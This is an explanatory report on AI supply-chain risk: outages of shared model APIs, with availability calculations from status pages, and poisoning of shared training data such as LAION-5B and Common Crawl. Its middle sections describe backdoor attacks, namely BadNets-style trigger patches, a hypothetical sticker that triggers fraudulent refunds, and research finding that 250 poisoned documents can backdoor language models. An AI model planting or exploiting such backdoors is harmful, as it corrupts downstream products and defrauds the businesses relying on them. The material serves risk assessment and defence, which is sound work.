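# Single points of failure in AI supply chains: outages of shared model services and poisoning of shared training data

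## What AI applications share, and the two ways it can fail them

An artificial intelligence (AI) supply chain consists of the companies that run AI models, the groups that publish the data the models learn from, and the businesses that turn both into products. A wide range of products depends on a small number of foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to terms and attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this pattern as common. Many developers also train their models on the same public collections of web pages and images.

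A single point of failure is a component whose failure alone stops or corrupts everything that relies on it. TechTarget's *single point of failure (SPOF)*, a dictionary entry for IT staff, gives the example of a data centre where an application runs on only one server, so the application goes down whenever the server does. The entry is about stoppages, but corruption matters just as much for AI, because a model trained on bad data keeps running and can corrupt the applications that rely on it.

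### One model behind many products

Training a large model is expensive, so most businesses rent one from a provider, a company that runs a model and sells access to it, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The customer's software sends requests to the model through a model API (application programming interface). Each request contains text or images and a key that identifies the account. The provider's computers run the model and send back the answer over the internet. Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025), who cover eight such services in *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, note that developers with a key don't have to build or train anything themselves.

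A downstream application is a product or process that relies on someone else's model, or on a model trained on someone else's data. Some businesses pay a provider to run the model for them. Others download a model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers set by training, and run it on their own machines. These businesses don't depend on the provider for daily operation, but they still inherit whatever the model learned.

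An imaginary furniture shop sells online and runs a customer-service assistant. When a customer asks about a late delivery, the assistant sends the question to one provider's API and shows the customer the reply. When a customer reports damage and uploads a photograph, a different model assesses whether the table was broken in transit, and the shop pays a refund if the model's output is yes. The shop downloaded this image model for free and runs it on its own server. The model's makers trained it on a public dataset of captioned web pictures, which nobody at the shop has looked at.

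### Where the training data comes from

Developers train models in two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns general patterns from a vast amount of mostly unlabelled material. For a language model, this means repeatedly adjusting its weights until it predicts the next fragment of text well. In fine-tuning, developers prepare the model for a particular job by training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as polite replies to customers or photographs of scratched tables.

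Pretraining needs more data than anyone can check by hand. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters (weights) may need 11 trillion tokens, or text fragments. Developers therefore take what they can from the web, and many start from a public dataset that someone else assembled.

Some of these are URL-index datasets, in which the publisher releases a list of web addresses with captions and each user downloads the content anew. The best documented is LAION-5B, a set of 5.85 billion image-text pairs (Schuhmann, Beaumont et al., 2022). Each entry holds an image's address, caption, height and width, and a few automatic scores, such as how well the picture and caption match. LAION, the non-profit that publishes the list, stresses in its *Safety Review for LAION 5B* that the list contains no pictures. Publishers choose this form because storing the images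 would cost too much or because copyright and privacy rules prevent it. The list stays fixed, but whoever controls an address can change what it serves, so two teams that work through the same list in different years can end up with different pictures under the same captions.

A snapshot dataset is a stored copy of web content taken at a set time. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its articles, known as dumps. Common Crawl, an organisation that has archived the web since 2008, releases a new snapshot roughly every month. In 2022, Schuhmann and colleagues put the size of a recent one at around 3 billion pages. Everybody who downloads a given snapshot gets the same content, so later tampering with the source pages can't affect it. But the snapshot also preserves whatever was on a page when it was captured. If a vandal rewrites an article just before capture and an editor corrects it an hour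 later, the correction repairs the live page but not the snapshot. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) makes the same distinction between the two forms, calling them "distributed" and "centralized" datasets, and shows that each has its own weakness.

Datasets also depend on one another. Schuhmann and colleagues built LAION-5B by extracting image addresses and captions from the web archive Common Crawl. They then used CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a text fits an image, to discard around 90 per cent of some 50 billion candidates. The developers of Stable Diffusion, a freely available image generator, trained it on subsets of LAION-5B. A product that uses Stable Diffusion thus depends on Common Crawl, LAION-5B and CLIP, and its makers may have heard of none of them. Schuhmann and colleagues recommended their dataset for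 academic research only and advised against deploying models trained on it without careful study. A shop that downloads a finished image model may never see that advice.

### Loss of service and corrupted data

Chu and colleagues define an outage as time during which a service is unavailable. They call it major if most users experience it and partial if a relatively small fraction do. An incident is an operational problem that may or may not cause an outage. For instance, on 29 September 2026, errors began at 14:00 UTC in Anthropic's chatbot, its coding tool and part of its API traffic, and most services had recovered by 14:59, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors on claude.ai, Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Claude API* (2026).

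If the furniture shop had relied on that API, some customers' questions would suddenly have returned errors. The staff would have noticed quickly, if only from the complaints. The public also noticed another Claude outage, on 13 November 2026, when the complaint-tracking site Downdetector showed 2,895 reports at one point against a normal level of two, according to Mint's *Anthropic Claude AI down, Status update*. The shop's image model, on its own server, would have kept sorting photographs. Once the provider had fixed the fault, the assistant would have worked as before without any repair by the shop, although Anthropic warned that some messages sent during the September outage might not have been saved. A second provider in reserve would have covered the gap, though perhaps not on a morning like 3 September 2026, when ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were all down at once, as Walker (2026) reported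 in *Widespread AI outage underway*.

Training data can fail applications in a different way, through data poisoning, which means deliberately placing material in the data to change how the trained model behaves. One aim is to create a backdoor, a behaviour learned in training that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Vassilev and colleagues trace the idea to a 2017 experiment called BadNets. The researchers added a small patch to some of an image classifier's training images and relabelled those images with a category of their choice. The classifier learned to assign any picture with the patch to that category, whatever else the picture showed.

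Suppose someone did this to the data behind the shop's image model, with a green sticker as the patch and "broken furniture" as the category. The poisoned pictures enter the dataset in spring. The model's makers train on them in summer, the shop installs the model in winter, and the following year a customer puts a green sticker on an undamaged table and collects a refund. Nothing in the shop's systems ever looks wrong, because the model still returns well-formed answers at its usual speed and is as accurate as ever on photographs without the sticker.

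Deleting the poisoned pictures from the dataset doesn't fix the shop's copy of the model, which has already learned from them. It will keep paying for green stickers until someone retrains or corrects it. Further training on clean examples might not be enough, since Vassilev and colleagues point to studies in which backdoors survived both fine-tuning and additional safety training.

Training data can be harmful without an attacker. Contamination is harmful or false material in training data that nobody put there in order to change a model. It differs from poisoning in intent, which has no effect on how a model learns from the data. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B included links to suspected child sexual abuse material. LAION withdrew the dataset, and *Releasing Re-LAION-5B* (LAION, 2024) announced a cleaned version in August 2024. The shop can therefore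 be affected even if nobody would bother to attack a furniture retailer, because a public dataset can be contaminated, or poisoned by someone who does not have the shop in mind.

The rented model, though, can fail in both ways. Besides depending on the provider's service, it also learned from web text, and the shop knows even less about that text than about the image dataset. Outages at the provider don't affect the downloaded model, but a breakdown of the shop's own server would.

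### Two kinds of evidence

Anyone can count outages, because providers post them on public status pages with the time of each step from the first investigation to the fix. Chu and colleagues built their dataset from those pages and found 104 outages of OpenAI's API over the 43 months up to August 2024. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026) reports a more recent count from OpenAI's status page of roughly 166 incidents in about nine months, many of them presumably small. Engineers can also sort failures by cause. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) divides 156 severe incidents in model serving into failures of infrastructure, model configuration, the software that runs the model, and operations. The people who sorted the incidents largely agreed with one another (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.89, where 1 is perfect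 agreement), which suggests that the categories are real enough to be useful.

This record is flawed, mainly because providers write their own status pages. Chu and colleagues found outages with no matching incident report. The shop can still use past outages to estimate how many hours a year its assistant will be unavailable, and weigh that against the cost of a reserve.

For poisoning there is no such series. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset. The cases that Vassilev and colleagues list are of another sort:

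- Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and took down within a day, after users had taught it to misbehave;
- Gmail's spam filter, which attackers tried to skew by sending millions of emails;
- VirusTotal, a malware-checking service, where someone submitted altered samples of a ransomware family so that the service would misclassify it.

All three systems kept learning from whatever the public sent them after release. They prove that people will poison a model when they can, but they don't show how often people poison datasets that a publisher assembles once and thousands of developers then reuse. Some people do have a motive to try. In August 2026, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* described activists who encourage one another to spread corrupted material for future models to absorb. The article adds that AI companies filter their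 data, which makes a commercial model considerably harder to poison, and it names no model that the activists have damaged.

So short a list offers little comfort, because a successful attack would be hard to see. The Legal 500's *When The Model Becomes The Crime Scene* (2026), a guide for lawyers who handle security breaches, points out that the poisoning may precede the first odd behaviour by weeks or months, and that a compromised model produces no clear log entry showing the tampering. Its outputs shift in ways that are difficult to tell from normal drift. A backdoor is even harder to find, because an ordinary test will not contain the trigger. Outsiders also cannot inspect the training data of most commercial models.

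Most of what is known about the effects of poisoning therefore comes from researchers who poison their own models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with up to 13 billion parameters, and planted a backdoor that made a model write gibberish whenever a prompt contained the trigger. At every model size they tried, 250 poisoned documents were enough. They could measure the effect exactly because they had chosen the trigger and placed the documents themselves, an advantage the furniture shop will never have. Such experiments show that an attack can work and on what scale, but not how likely it is that someone has tampered with the data behind the shop's image model. To judge that, the shop has to ask where the data came from and who could have changed it.

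## Mapping what an application depends on

A dependency map lists the outside components an application needs, who controls each one, and what would happen if it stopped working or changed. To map services, the person drawing it follows a request from the application to the computers that answer it. To map data, they work back from the model to the material it learned from. They cite a public document or a supplier's answer for each entry, or mark it "unknown". Unknown entries should stay on the map because two of them may turn out to be the same company.

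### From the application to the data centre

Following one real request helps show what an application depends on. When a customer asks the furniture shop about a late delivery, the question may first reach a gateway, software that chooses which of several providers receives each request. The gateway forwards the question to the model API, usually through a content delivery network, a set of servers in many places that receive traffic near the user, block attacks and pass on the rest. A login service checks the account's key. The model runs on machines in one data centre within a cloud region, a group of data centres that a cloud company operates in one area.

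The assistant also has to look up the order in the courier's tracking system. It uses a connector, which lets a model read from or act on outside software. The tracking system has its own login service, network and cloud region, so every connector adds another chain of dependencies to the map.

| Layer | What public documents show | What to ask the supplier | What usually stays undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
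| Gateway | Which providers it supports | What happens to requests if the gateway itself stops? | Its internal design |
| Model API | Past incidents, available models, retirement dates | Does the API share servers with the provider's chatbot? | How the provider divides capacity among customers |
| Login service | Sometimes a separate line on the status page | Do existing keys still work when staff can't log in? | Which other products rely on it |
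| Content delivery network | Its owner, often visible in the address records and reply headers | Is there a route around it? | The settings that could block traffic by mistake |
| Cloud region | Available regions, if the customer buys the model through a cloud company | Which regions serve this account, and can it move? | Which region handled a given request |
| Data centre | Large leases and building projects | Could the loss of one site stop the service? | Which site runs which model |
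| Connectors | The outside company's own status page | Who hosts the system, and where? | That company's suppliers |

Many suppliers also publish a list of subprocessors, the other companies that handle customers' personal data for them. This list is often the most useful document for tracing service dependencies, although it doesn't show which product depends on which company. The brand on an API also doesn't show who owns the machines, since a provider can rent them from a competitor, as Anthropic does from SpaceX.

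The shop built its own assistant, so it at least knows which API the assistant calls. But *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025) reports, from a survey of 495 US decision-makers, that companies buy 76 per cent of their AI uses ready-made. A shop that had bought its assistant would first have to ask the seller which model it runs on and whether the seller could swap that model without notice.

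### From the model back to its data

On the data side, the shop should first record the exact model file, with its version and its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters them. The next entry is the base model, which developers fine-tuned to make this one. The shop should then list the datasets for both stages of training, the web crawls (automated collections of pages) behind them, and the firms that the developers paid to label examples.

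For a downloaded model, much of this information may be on its model card, the page describing it on a site such as Hugging Face, where developers share models and datasets. The card has fields for the base model and the datasets, but the uploader fills them in and can leave them empty. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used these fields to draw family trees in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, a study of 1.86 million models on the site. They found that the cards of derived models tend to be shorter and rely more on templates than those of the models they came from. A product built on the fourth model in a line may therefore come with less documentation than the first model had, although the fourth model has more history to document.

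An assessor who knows a dataset's name can usually find out how it was built, because the publishers of large public datasets tend to explain this, as those of LAION-5B did. Finding the names of the datasets behind a commercial model is much harder. In *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, a study for the Mozilla Foundation, Baack (2024) notes that OpenAI and Meta gave no information about the training data of GPT-4 and Llama 2.

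A dependency map should list data filters separately from the data itself. Common Crawl deliberately leaves hate speech in its archive, partly because some researchers want to study it, and expects users to remove what they don't want. Baack found that most model developers used a version that someone else had filtered. Two popular versions were C4, from Google's parent company Alphabet, and Pile-CC, from the research group EleutherAI. If C4's filter misses a harmful page, that page is in the data of everyone who trains on C4.

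Labelling firms are the hardest part of the data supply chain to trace. To turn a language model into a chatbot, developers commonly pay people to rank several answers to the same question and to write ideal answers. For the shop's image model, someone had to decide which photographs showed a broken table. Developers rarely disclose which firms employ these people. The shop can still ask who did the labelling, what instructions they had, and whether a second person checked their work.

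Suppose the shop has now asked all its questions. Its map might look like this:

| Component | The shop's entry | How it knows |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | None; the assistant calls one provider directly | Its own code |
| Model API | One provider, one account | Contract |
| Login service | The provider's own; existing keys work without it | Provider's answer |
| Content delivery network | An outside company | Reply headers |
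| Cloud region and data centre | Unknown | Provider declined to answer |
| Connector | The courier's tracking system, in a single cloud region | Courier's answer |
| Assistant's training data | Web pages and licensed material; few names | Provider's public summary |
| Image model | A stored copy on the shop's server, with its hash | Its own records |
| Base model | An open image model | Model card |
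| Datasets | A public list of captioned web pictures, plus photographs of damaged furniture | Model card |
| Crawl | Common Crawl | Paper on the dataset |
| Labelling firm | Unknown | The makers did not reply |

The courier is probably the least expected dependency. If its cloud region fails, the assistant will still chat but won't be able to find parcels, and the model provider's status page will show nothing wrong. More searching won't fill in the two unknown rows. The shop could ask the model provider to name its cloud region in their next contract, but it has no contract with the people who gave away the image model.

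### Bills of materials and training-data summaries

Collecting answers by email is slow, and a new model version can make them out of date. Software companies can partly solve this with a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of a program's components. When someone discovers a flaw in a component, a company can search its SBOMs for every product that contains that component.

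The two main formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security non-profit OWASP. CycloneDX added fields for models and datasets in 2023, and SPDX added them in 2024. The shop could use either format to record in one file which base model its image model descends from and which dataset that base model was trained on. Someone would still have to know this information to enter it.

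Governments have started to set out what a software bill of materials (SBOM) should include for AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) quotes the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) as arguing in 2023 that SBOMs should cover AI models and their dependencies, including data. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of minimum elements for AI. These add to the elements for ordinary software, which CISA and partner agencies updated that July. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* (2026) explains that the July version also applies to AI software and to software that customers rent online.

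The G7 list has seven groups of elements, and several match the map closely. The model entry covers the model's producer, version, hash and lineage, including any model that developers fine-tuned to make it. The dataset entry covers where the data came from, how the developers collected, cleaned and labelled it, and whether it derives largely from another dataset. An element for the whole system covers data flows, with the APIs of outside services as an example. With a complete file of this kind, the shop would not have needed to send most of its emails.

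It would still have gaps. The most basic is that the G7 elements are voluntary, and an author who can't obtain a model's hash, for instance, may enter it as unknown. The infrastructure group covers supporting software and links to a list of hardware, if one exists, but it has no element for the cloud region, the login service or the content delivery network, so a company worried about outages would learn little from it. The dataset entry has a place for labelling steps, but the guidance doesn't explicitly include the labelling firm's name.

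The guidance suggests a hash of the dataset file, which works well for a snapshot dataset. For a URL-index dataset, the hash covers only the list of addresses, so it stays the same even if a picture at one of those addresses changes.

Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a law firm's reading of the guidance, points out another omission. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group considered an element for how much an AI system can decide on its own, and left it out. The group accepts that this information could help people judge the damage from a compromised system, but notes that different countries may handle it through other rules. For the shop, the element would distinguish a model that flags a photograph for a human from one that pays the refund itself.

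The European Union's AI Act instead requires companies that put a general-purpose model on the EU market, including a free, open one, to publish a summary of the content they trained it on. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. The European Commission's template asks developers to name the large public datasets they used, describe their web crawling and list the domains from which they took the most content. It also has sections on licensed data, data from users and synthetic data, which is material that other models generated.

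This can roughly fill in the assistant's row on the map. But the summary doesn't list individual pages or require the names of all private data suppliers, and it covers none of the service side. It's written for people to read, so software can't check it against a list of withdrawn datasets. It may not help with the image model either, because a model that only sorts photographs of furniture is unlikely to count as general-purpose. The shop would have to look for a summary of the base model and hope that the model card named the right base model.

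### How many others use the same components

A map shows what one application relies on. Assessing concentration, the degree to which many users depend on few suppliers, requires evidence about many applications, and that evidence is better for open training data than for commercial APIs.

Baack read the papers accompanying 47 text-generating models released between 2019 and October 2023, which came from two regularly updated academic surveys. At least 30 of the models, or 64 per cent, had used a filtered version of Common Crawl in pretraining. The true share may have been higher, because Baack had to count models with undisclosed data as unknown. The count is now out of date, and it left out image generators. It also made no distinction between models that used a little Common Crawl data and those that used a lot, such as GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model that took more than 80 per cent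 of its training tokens from Common Crawl.

More recent open collections rely even more heavily on Common Crawl. Dolma 3, DCLM and FineWeb are large public datasets for training language models. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Common Crawl supplies 97 per cent of the available documents in Dolma 3 and all of those in the other two, citing the papers that introduced the datasets. Mixing DCLM with FineWeb would therefore not reduce a developer's dependence on Common Crawl.

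Using several monthly snapshots doesn't spread the risk much either. Common Crawl's main engineer told Baack that about half the addresses in each crawl have appeared in earlier ones. The most heavily linked sites, such as Wikipedia, are always included. The organisation had only three employees when Baack collected the data in 2023. Common Crawl also stores its archive in a single Amazon cloud region, in Northern Virginia. An outage there could delay training of new models, but it wouldn't affect models already trained.

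None of this shows how much the leading commercial models use Common Crawl today. A companion paper, *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024), notes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI run their own crawlers. These companies' data may be more independent, though their crawlers all visit the same web.

The best-known estimates of market share for model APIs come from investors in the companies being ranked. Tully and colleagues, writing for Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimated that Anthropic received 40 per cent of business spending on language-model APIs in 2025, OpenAI 27 per cent and Google 21 per cent. Together, the three companies received 88 per cent. Tully and colleagues asked respondents how they divided their work among models, weighted the answers by the size of each application, and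 checked the result against public financial figures.

A month later, Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) estimated in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* that OpenAI received about 56 per cent of large companies' spending on models. They work for Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI. Their survey covered 100 executives, not chosen at random, at companies with at least $500 million in revenue, and it excluded the AI coding start-ups that spend heavily on Anthropic's models. Differences in sampling could explain much of the gap, but each firm found its own investment in the lead, so bias may also have played a part. The order of the companies is therefore doubtful. The finding that a few companies take most of the money is much more reliable, since both firms reached it despite their opposing interests.

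Payment records avoid some of the problems of surveys. Ramp sells corporate cards and expense software and can see which AI companies its customers pay. In October 2026, 44.8 per cent of them paid Anthropic, 40.6 per cent OpenAI and 6.3 per cent SpaceXAI, according to Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*. These are shares of customers, not of API use, so a business with one chatbot subscription counts as much as one that sends millions of requests. This matters because 1 per cent of businesses bring in 80 per cent of the two leaders' revenue. The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* (2026) adds that Ramp's customers are mostly American. Ramp (2026) says it probably undercounts Google, which bundles its models with office software.

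Data on how spending is split among AI providers is harder to find. The German stock-market article *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), citing Ramp, reports that 58.7 per cent of recorded spending on AI computing went to Anthropic and 37.2 per cent to OpenAI in the week to 15 November. Even if these figures are right, spending data would miss the shop's image model because the shop paid nothing for it.

Many businesses pay more than one AI provider. Kharazian reports that 56.8 per cent of Ramp's customers paid for AI of any kind in October. Since the shares for Anthropic and OpenAI add up to 85.4 per cent, at least 28.6 per cent must have paid both. Earlier in the year, the figure was 16 per cent, as Kharazian (2026) reported in *Anthropic's breakout month*. Often this may only mean that the engineers prefer one model and the sales team another, not that the business is protected against an outage.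 In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied API records from Microsoft's cloud and from OpenRouter, a gateway, and found that more firms were using several models over time, but most still concentrated their use on one. On a dependency map, a second provider counts as a reserve only if the application can send its requests there.

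## Measuring how often a model service fails and for how long

Before the furniture shop pays for a second provider, it needs to estimate how many hours a year its assistant will be out of action. Engineers usually describe a service's record with three figures:

- Availability is the share of time during which the service works.
- Mean time to resolve is the average time from the start of the provider's investigation to the moment it declares the incident over.
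- Mean time between failures is the average time from the start of one incident to the start of the next.

### Calculating the figures from a status page

The timestamped posts on a status page usually carry the labels "investigating", "identified", "monitoring" and "resolved". "Monitoring" means that engineers have applied a fix and are checking whether it works.

Suppose the shop's assistant runs on Claude, and the shop wants to know how the API performed from 3 to 16 November 2026. On its status page, Anthropic (2026) lists three incidents in those 14 days that affected the API by name:

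| Date | First post (UTC) | Resolved (UTC) | Time between posts | Time the errors lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 November | 08:28 | 08:54 | 26 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 13 November | 13:09 | 15:38 | 149 minutes | Not stated |
| 16 November | 07:49 | 09:04 | 75 minutes | 73 minutes |

The mean time to resolve is the average of 26, 149 and 75 minutes, or about 83 minutes. The mean time between failures is just under four days. To calculate availability, the shop should use the duration of the errors where Anthropic gives it, for a total of 236 minutes (14 + 149 + 73). Two weeks contain 20,160 minutes, so the API was available 98.83 per cent of the time. Three incidents are too few for a forecast, but the same method works for a year of data. The shop should count a further four-minute overload, on 10 November, only if its assistant uses one of the two affected models.

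The choice between post times and error times can greatly change the measured length of an outage. Anthropic (2026) first posted about an outage at 23:57 on 14 August, but later reported that the errors had begun at 20:00. The errors stopped 14 minutes after that first post. Timing the incident from the posts would give 30 minutes instead of more than four hours.

Published availability can be higher than a simple count would suggest, because some providers discount partial outages. Chu and colleagues give the formula that OpenAI and others use:

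scaled outage minutes = major outage minutes + (0.3 × partial outage minutes)

Daily availability is then 100 per cent minus the scaled minutes as a percentage of the 1,440 minutes in a day. If all three November incidents counted as partial, the 236 minutes would shrink to 71 and availability would rise from 98.83 to 99.65 per cent. In the data that Chu and colleagues collected, Anthropic's API had 25 outages between July 2023 and August 2024, all of them partial, which lasted 1,675 minutes in total. Scaling reduces this to 502 minutes and raises availability from 99.72 to 99.92 per cent.

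The discount is reasonable for a provider averaging over all its customers, since a partial outage leaves most of them unaffected. It's much less useful to the shop, whose assistant either answers or doesn't. The factor also stays at 0.3 whether the outage affects 2 per cent of customers or 20 per cent.

Downtime in hours is the unavailable share of a period multiplied by the period's length. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) puts the Claude API's availability at around 99.05 per cent over the 90 days to late April 2026. Ninety days contain 2,160 hours, and 0.95 per cent of that is about 20.5 hours. If that figure already counted partial outages at only 30 per cent of their length, and every outage was partial, some customers would have had trouble during as many as 68 hours.

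### The record up to August 2024

The best historical baseline comes from Chu and colleagues, who collected 542 incident reports on eight services from OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI, a site where people chat with invented characters. The median time to resolve an incident was around an hour, ranging from 46 minutes for Anthropic's API to 79 minutes for ChatGPT. The mean was almost three hours because a few incidents lasted much longer. Between 6 and 8 per cent of each provider's incidents lasted more than a day. The shop's customers might accept an hour's wait for an answer about a late delivery, so the rare long outages are the main reason to have a reserve.

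For both companies' APIs, the median time between failures was about two days and the mean was over five, which suggests that incidents come in clusters. Many of these incidents were minor. OpenAI's API had no recorded outage on around 93 per cent of days.

OpenAI and Anthropic both had significantly more incidents on weekdays than at weekends, and incidents on all the services peaked between 8:00 and 16:00 Pacific time. Chu and colleagues suggest that this is because people use these services mostly for work. A business that is busy at the same hours will therefore do worse than the published average. If the shop gets 1,000 questions a week, with 100 arriving on Tuesday between 2 and 4 p.m., an outage in those two hours takes up 1.2 per cent of the week but affects 10 per cent of the questions.

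Only 6.15 per cent of the reports included a postmortem, the provider's account of what went wrong, and Anthropic published none for its API. Many reports also skipped stages, and in 11.55 per cent of cases the only post announced that the incident was over. About 60 per cent of the average resolution time for OpenAI's API came after engineers had put in a fix, while they checked that it worked, so many customers probably had their service back before the official end of an incident.

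*FAILS* (Battaglini-Fischer, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) describes a free tool from the same research group that others can use to repeat the analysis. It collects reports from status pages and calculates the recovery figures automatically. By 10 January 2025 it had found 225 reports from Anthropic and 414 from OpenAI, compared with the 141 and 365 that Chu and colleagues had counted up to the end of August. The increases may partly reflect more products or more careful reporting.

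### Outages in 2026

Ookla, a company that measures internet performance, used US complaints to Downdetector to count major disruption days, defined as days when a service received more than ten times its normal number of complaints. The leading AI services had six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026). Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Gemini for seven, Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two.

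Such a large rise probably reflects a real problem, but the count doesn't measure how long any service was down. Services that already receive many complaints on a normal day need a much bigger spike to pass the threshold, so the count makes them look more reliable. A service that gains users quickly may pass it more easily, depending on how Ookla sets the normal level. The 51 is a sum over the services, so a day on which two of them failed counts twice.

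The table converts the providers' own availability figures into hours lost over 90 days, shown in brackets. OpenAI (2026) published the figures for December 2025 to March 2026, and the June figures come from Anthropic's status page (2026). The early September figures come from Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*, which took them from both companies' pages.

| 90 days to | Source | Claude API | claude.ai | OpenAI APIs | ChatGPT |
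|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | OpenAI | – | – | 99.99% (0.2) | 99.91% (1.9) |
| Late April | Uptime Institute | 99.05% (20.5) | – | – | – |
| 10 June | Anthropic | 99.17% (17.9) | 98.82% (25.5) | – | – |
| 26 August | Anthropic | 99.46% (11.7) | 99.36% (13.8) | – | – |
| 4 September | Notebookcheck | 99.5% (10.8) | 99.4% (13.0) | 99.94% (1.3) | 99.64% (7.8) |

Uptime Institute, which studies the reliability of data centres, describes the April figure as substandard for business software. The Claude API's lost time had roughly halved by September, but it was still about eight times that of OpenAI's APIs. Some of this gap may come from how each company classifies incidents. OpenAI warns that its figures are averages over all models, customer tiers and types of error, so individual customers' experience may differ.

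The ranking of the two companies has changed over time. In the data up to August 2024, Anthropic's API averaged 99.92 per cent availability, against 99.82 per cent for OpenAI's. A good quarter is therefore a weak reason for the shop to commit to one provider for several years. The relevant row of the status page is the one for the service the shop uses, since ChatGPT lost about six times as many hours as OpenAI's APIs in the period to September.

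### What breaks and what repairs it

Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, has much better information about the causes of failures than any status page offers. Its researchers have published two studies of the company's internal records. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, April 2025) classifies severe incidents from a period of almost four years. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (November 2025) covers a later and much shorter period.

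| | Chen and colleagues | *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | Severe incidents, June 2020 to February 2024; number withheld | 156 severe incidents, April to June 2025 |
| Root causes | Infrastructure 27.2%; configuration 24.5%; code bugs 21.5%; customers' incorrect use 14.1%; operating errors 12.7% | Inference engine 60%; infrastructure 20%; model configuration 16%; operations 4% |
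| What ended the incident | Improvised fix 22.4%; recovery without intervention 19.7%; return to an earlier version 15.2%; configuration fix 13.0%; infrastructure fix 12.1%; action by customers or partners 10.0%; code fix 7.6% | Monitoring only 48%; urgent code or configuration change 28%; more capacity 10%; restart 9%; rerouting of traffic 4%; deletion of a deployment 1% |

The inference engine is the software that loads a model and runs each request. Its 60 per cent share doesn't prove that causes have changed since the earlier study, which had no such category. Researchers in that study might have classified an engine crash as a code bug and a memory shortage as an infrastructure problem. The earlier study also included failures to deploy or fine-tune a model, whereas the later one covered only running models for customers. In both studies, the researchers assigned each incident a single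 cause even when several had contributed.

About 40 per cent of incidents in the engine category were timeouts, in which a request took too long, and in 29 per cent the system ran out of a resource such as memory. Load therefore seems to explain a large share of these incidents, which would fit the weekday peaks in the public data.

Engineers often restore a service without correcting the original fault. Chen and colleagues attribute 21.5 per cent of incidents to code bugs, but code fixes ended only 7.6 per cent, because writing and testing new code takes longer than returning to an old version. In nearly half the incidents in the later study, engineers only had to monitor the service. A customer can't tell which kind of incident has begun, so it should retry briefly and then switch to whatever backup it has.

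Chen and colleagues left out incidents without a detailed explanation of the cause. The later study covers only levels 2 and 2.5 on Microsoft's severity scale, which runs from 0 (most critical) to 4, so it reveals little about the largest outages. Neither study shows how often Anthropic's or Google's systems fail for the same reasons.

### Why the records disagree

A provider may learn about a fault from its customers. Chen and colleagues found that people, including customers and engineers, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services before any automatic monitor did, compared with 13.7 per cent in its other cloud services. In the later study, automatic systems still missed about a quarter of incidents. An engineer then has to confirm the problem and somebody has to decide whether to post it, so a status page will often be late. The page itself can also fail.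 On the morning of 14 August, users couldn't reach Anthropic's status page for around three hours because of a faulty security certificate.

Complaints arrive sooner but are less precise. On 27 October, Downdetector showed a spike in reports about OpenAI while the company's status page had no new incident, according to International Business Times' *Is ChatGPT Down?*. On 1 December, the complaints were misleading. The dashboards where OpenAI's API customers check their usage had a fault, but requests to its models worked normally. Yet more than 80 per cent of the Downdetector reports at the time were about ChatGPT, according to a later International Business Times article with the same headline.

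Internal records include faults that the public may never hear about. About 96 per cent of the 156 Microsoft incidents affected a single endpoint, the address where customers send requests for a particular deployment. Such a fault might be too small to appear on a status page but still stop the service for every customer who uses that endpoint. Internal incidents can also last far longer than public ones. A quarter of those in April 2025 took more than about 32 hours to bring under control, and a quarter of those in May took more than 49 hours. In the public data, over 90 per cent of incidents ended within ten hours. The companies and definitions differ, but the gap is a reason not to treat the public median of an hour as the worst case.

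Independent tracking sites add to the confusion because they count different things. Pingoru's *OpenAI Outage History* (2026) shows that OpenAI had at least one open incident during 30 per cent of the hours in October. That figure covers every product and every level of severity, so a problem with advertising bills counts as much as a failure of the API. On 23 October, APIStatus.watch's *Is Claude Down?* gave Claude an availability of 85.33 per cent over 90 days, equivalent to 317 lost hours. The site appears to count degraded performance in any part of the service, and it lists one incident of more than six days that affected the page where developers manage their accounts. These incidents would have stopped the shop's assistant for far less than 317 hours.

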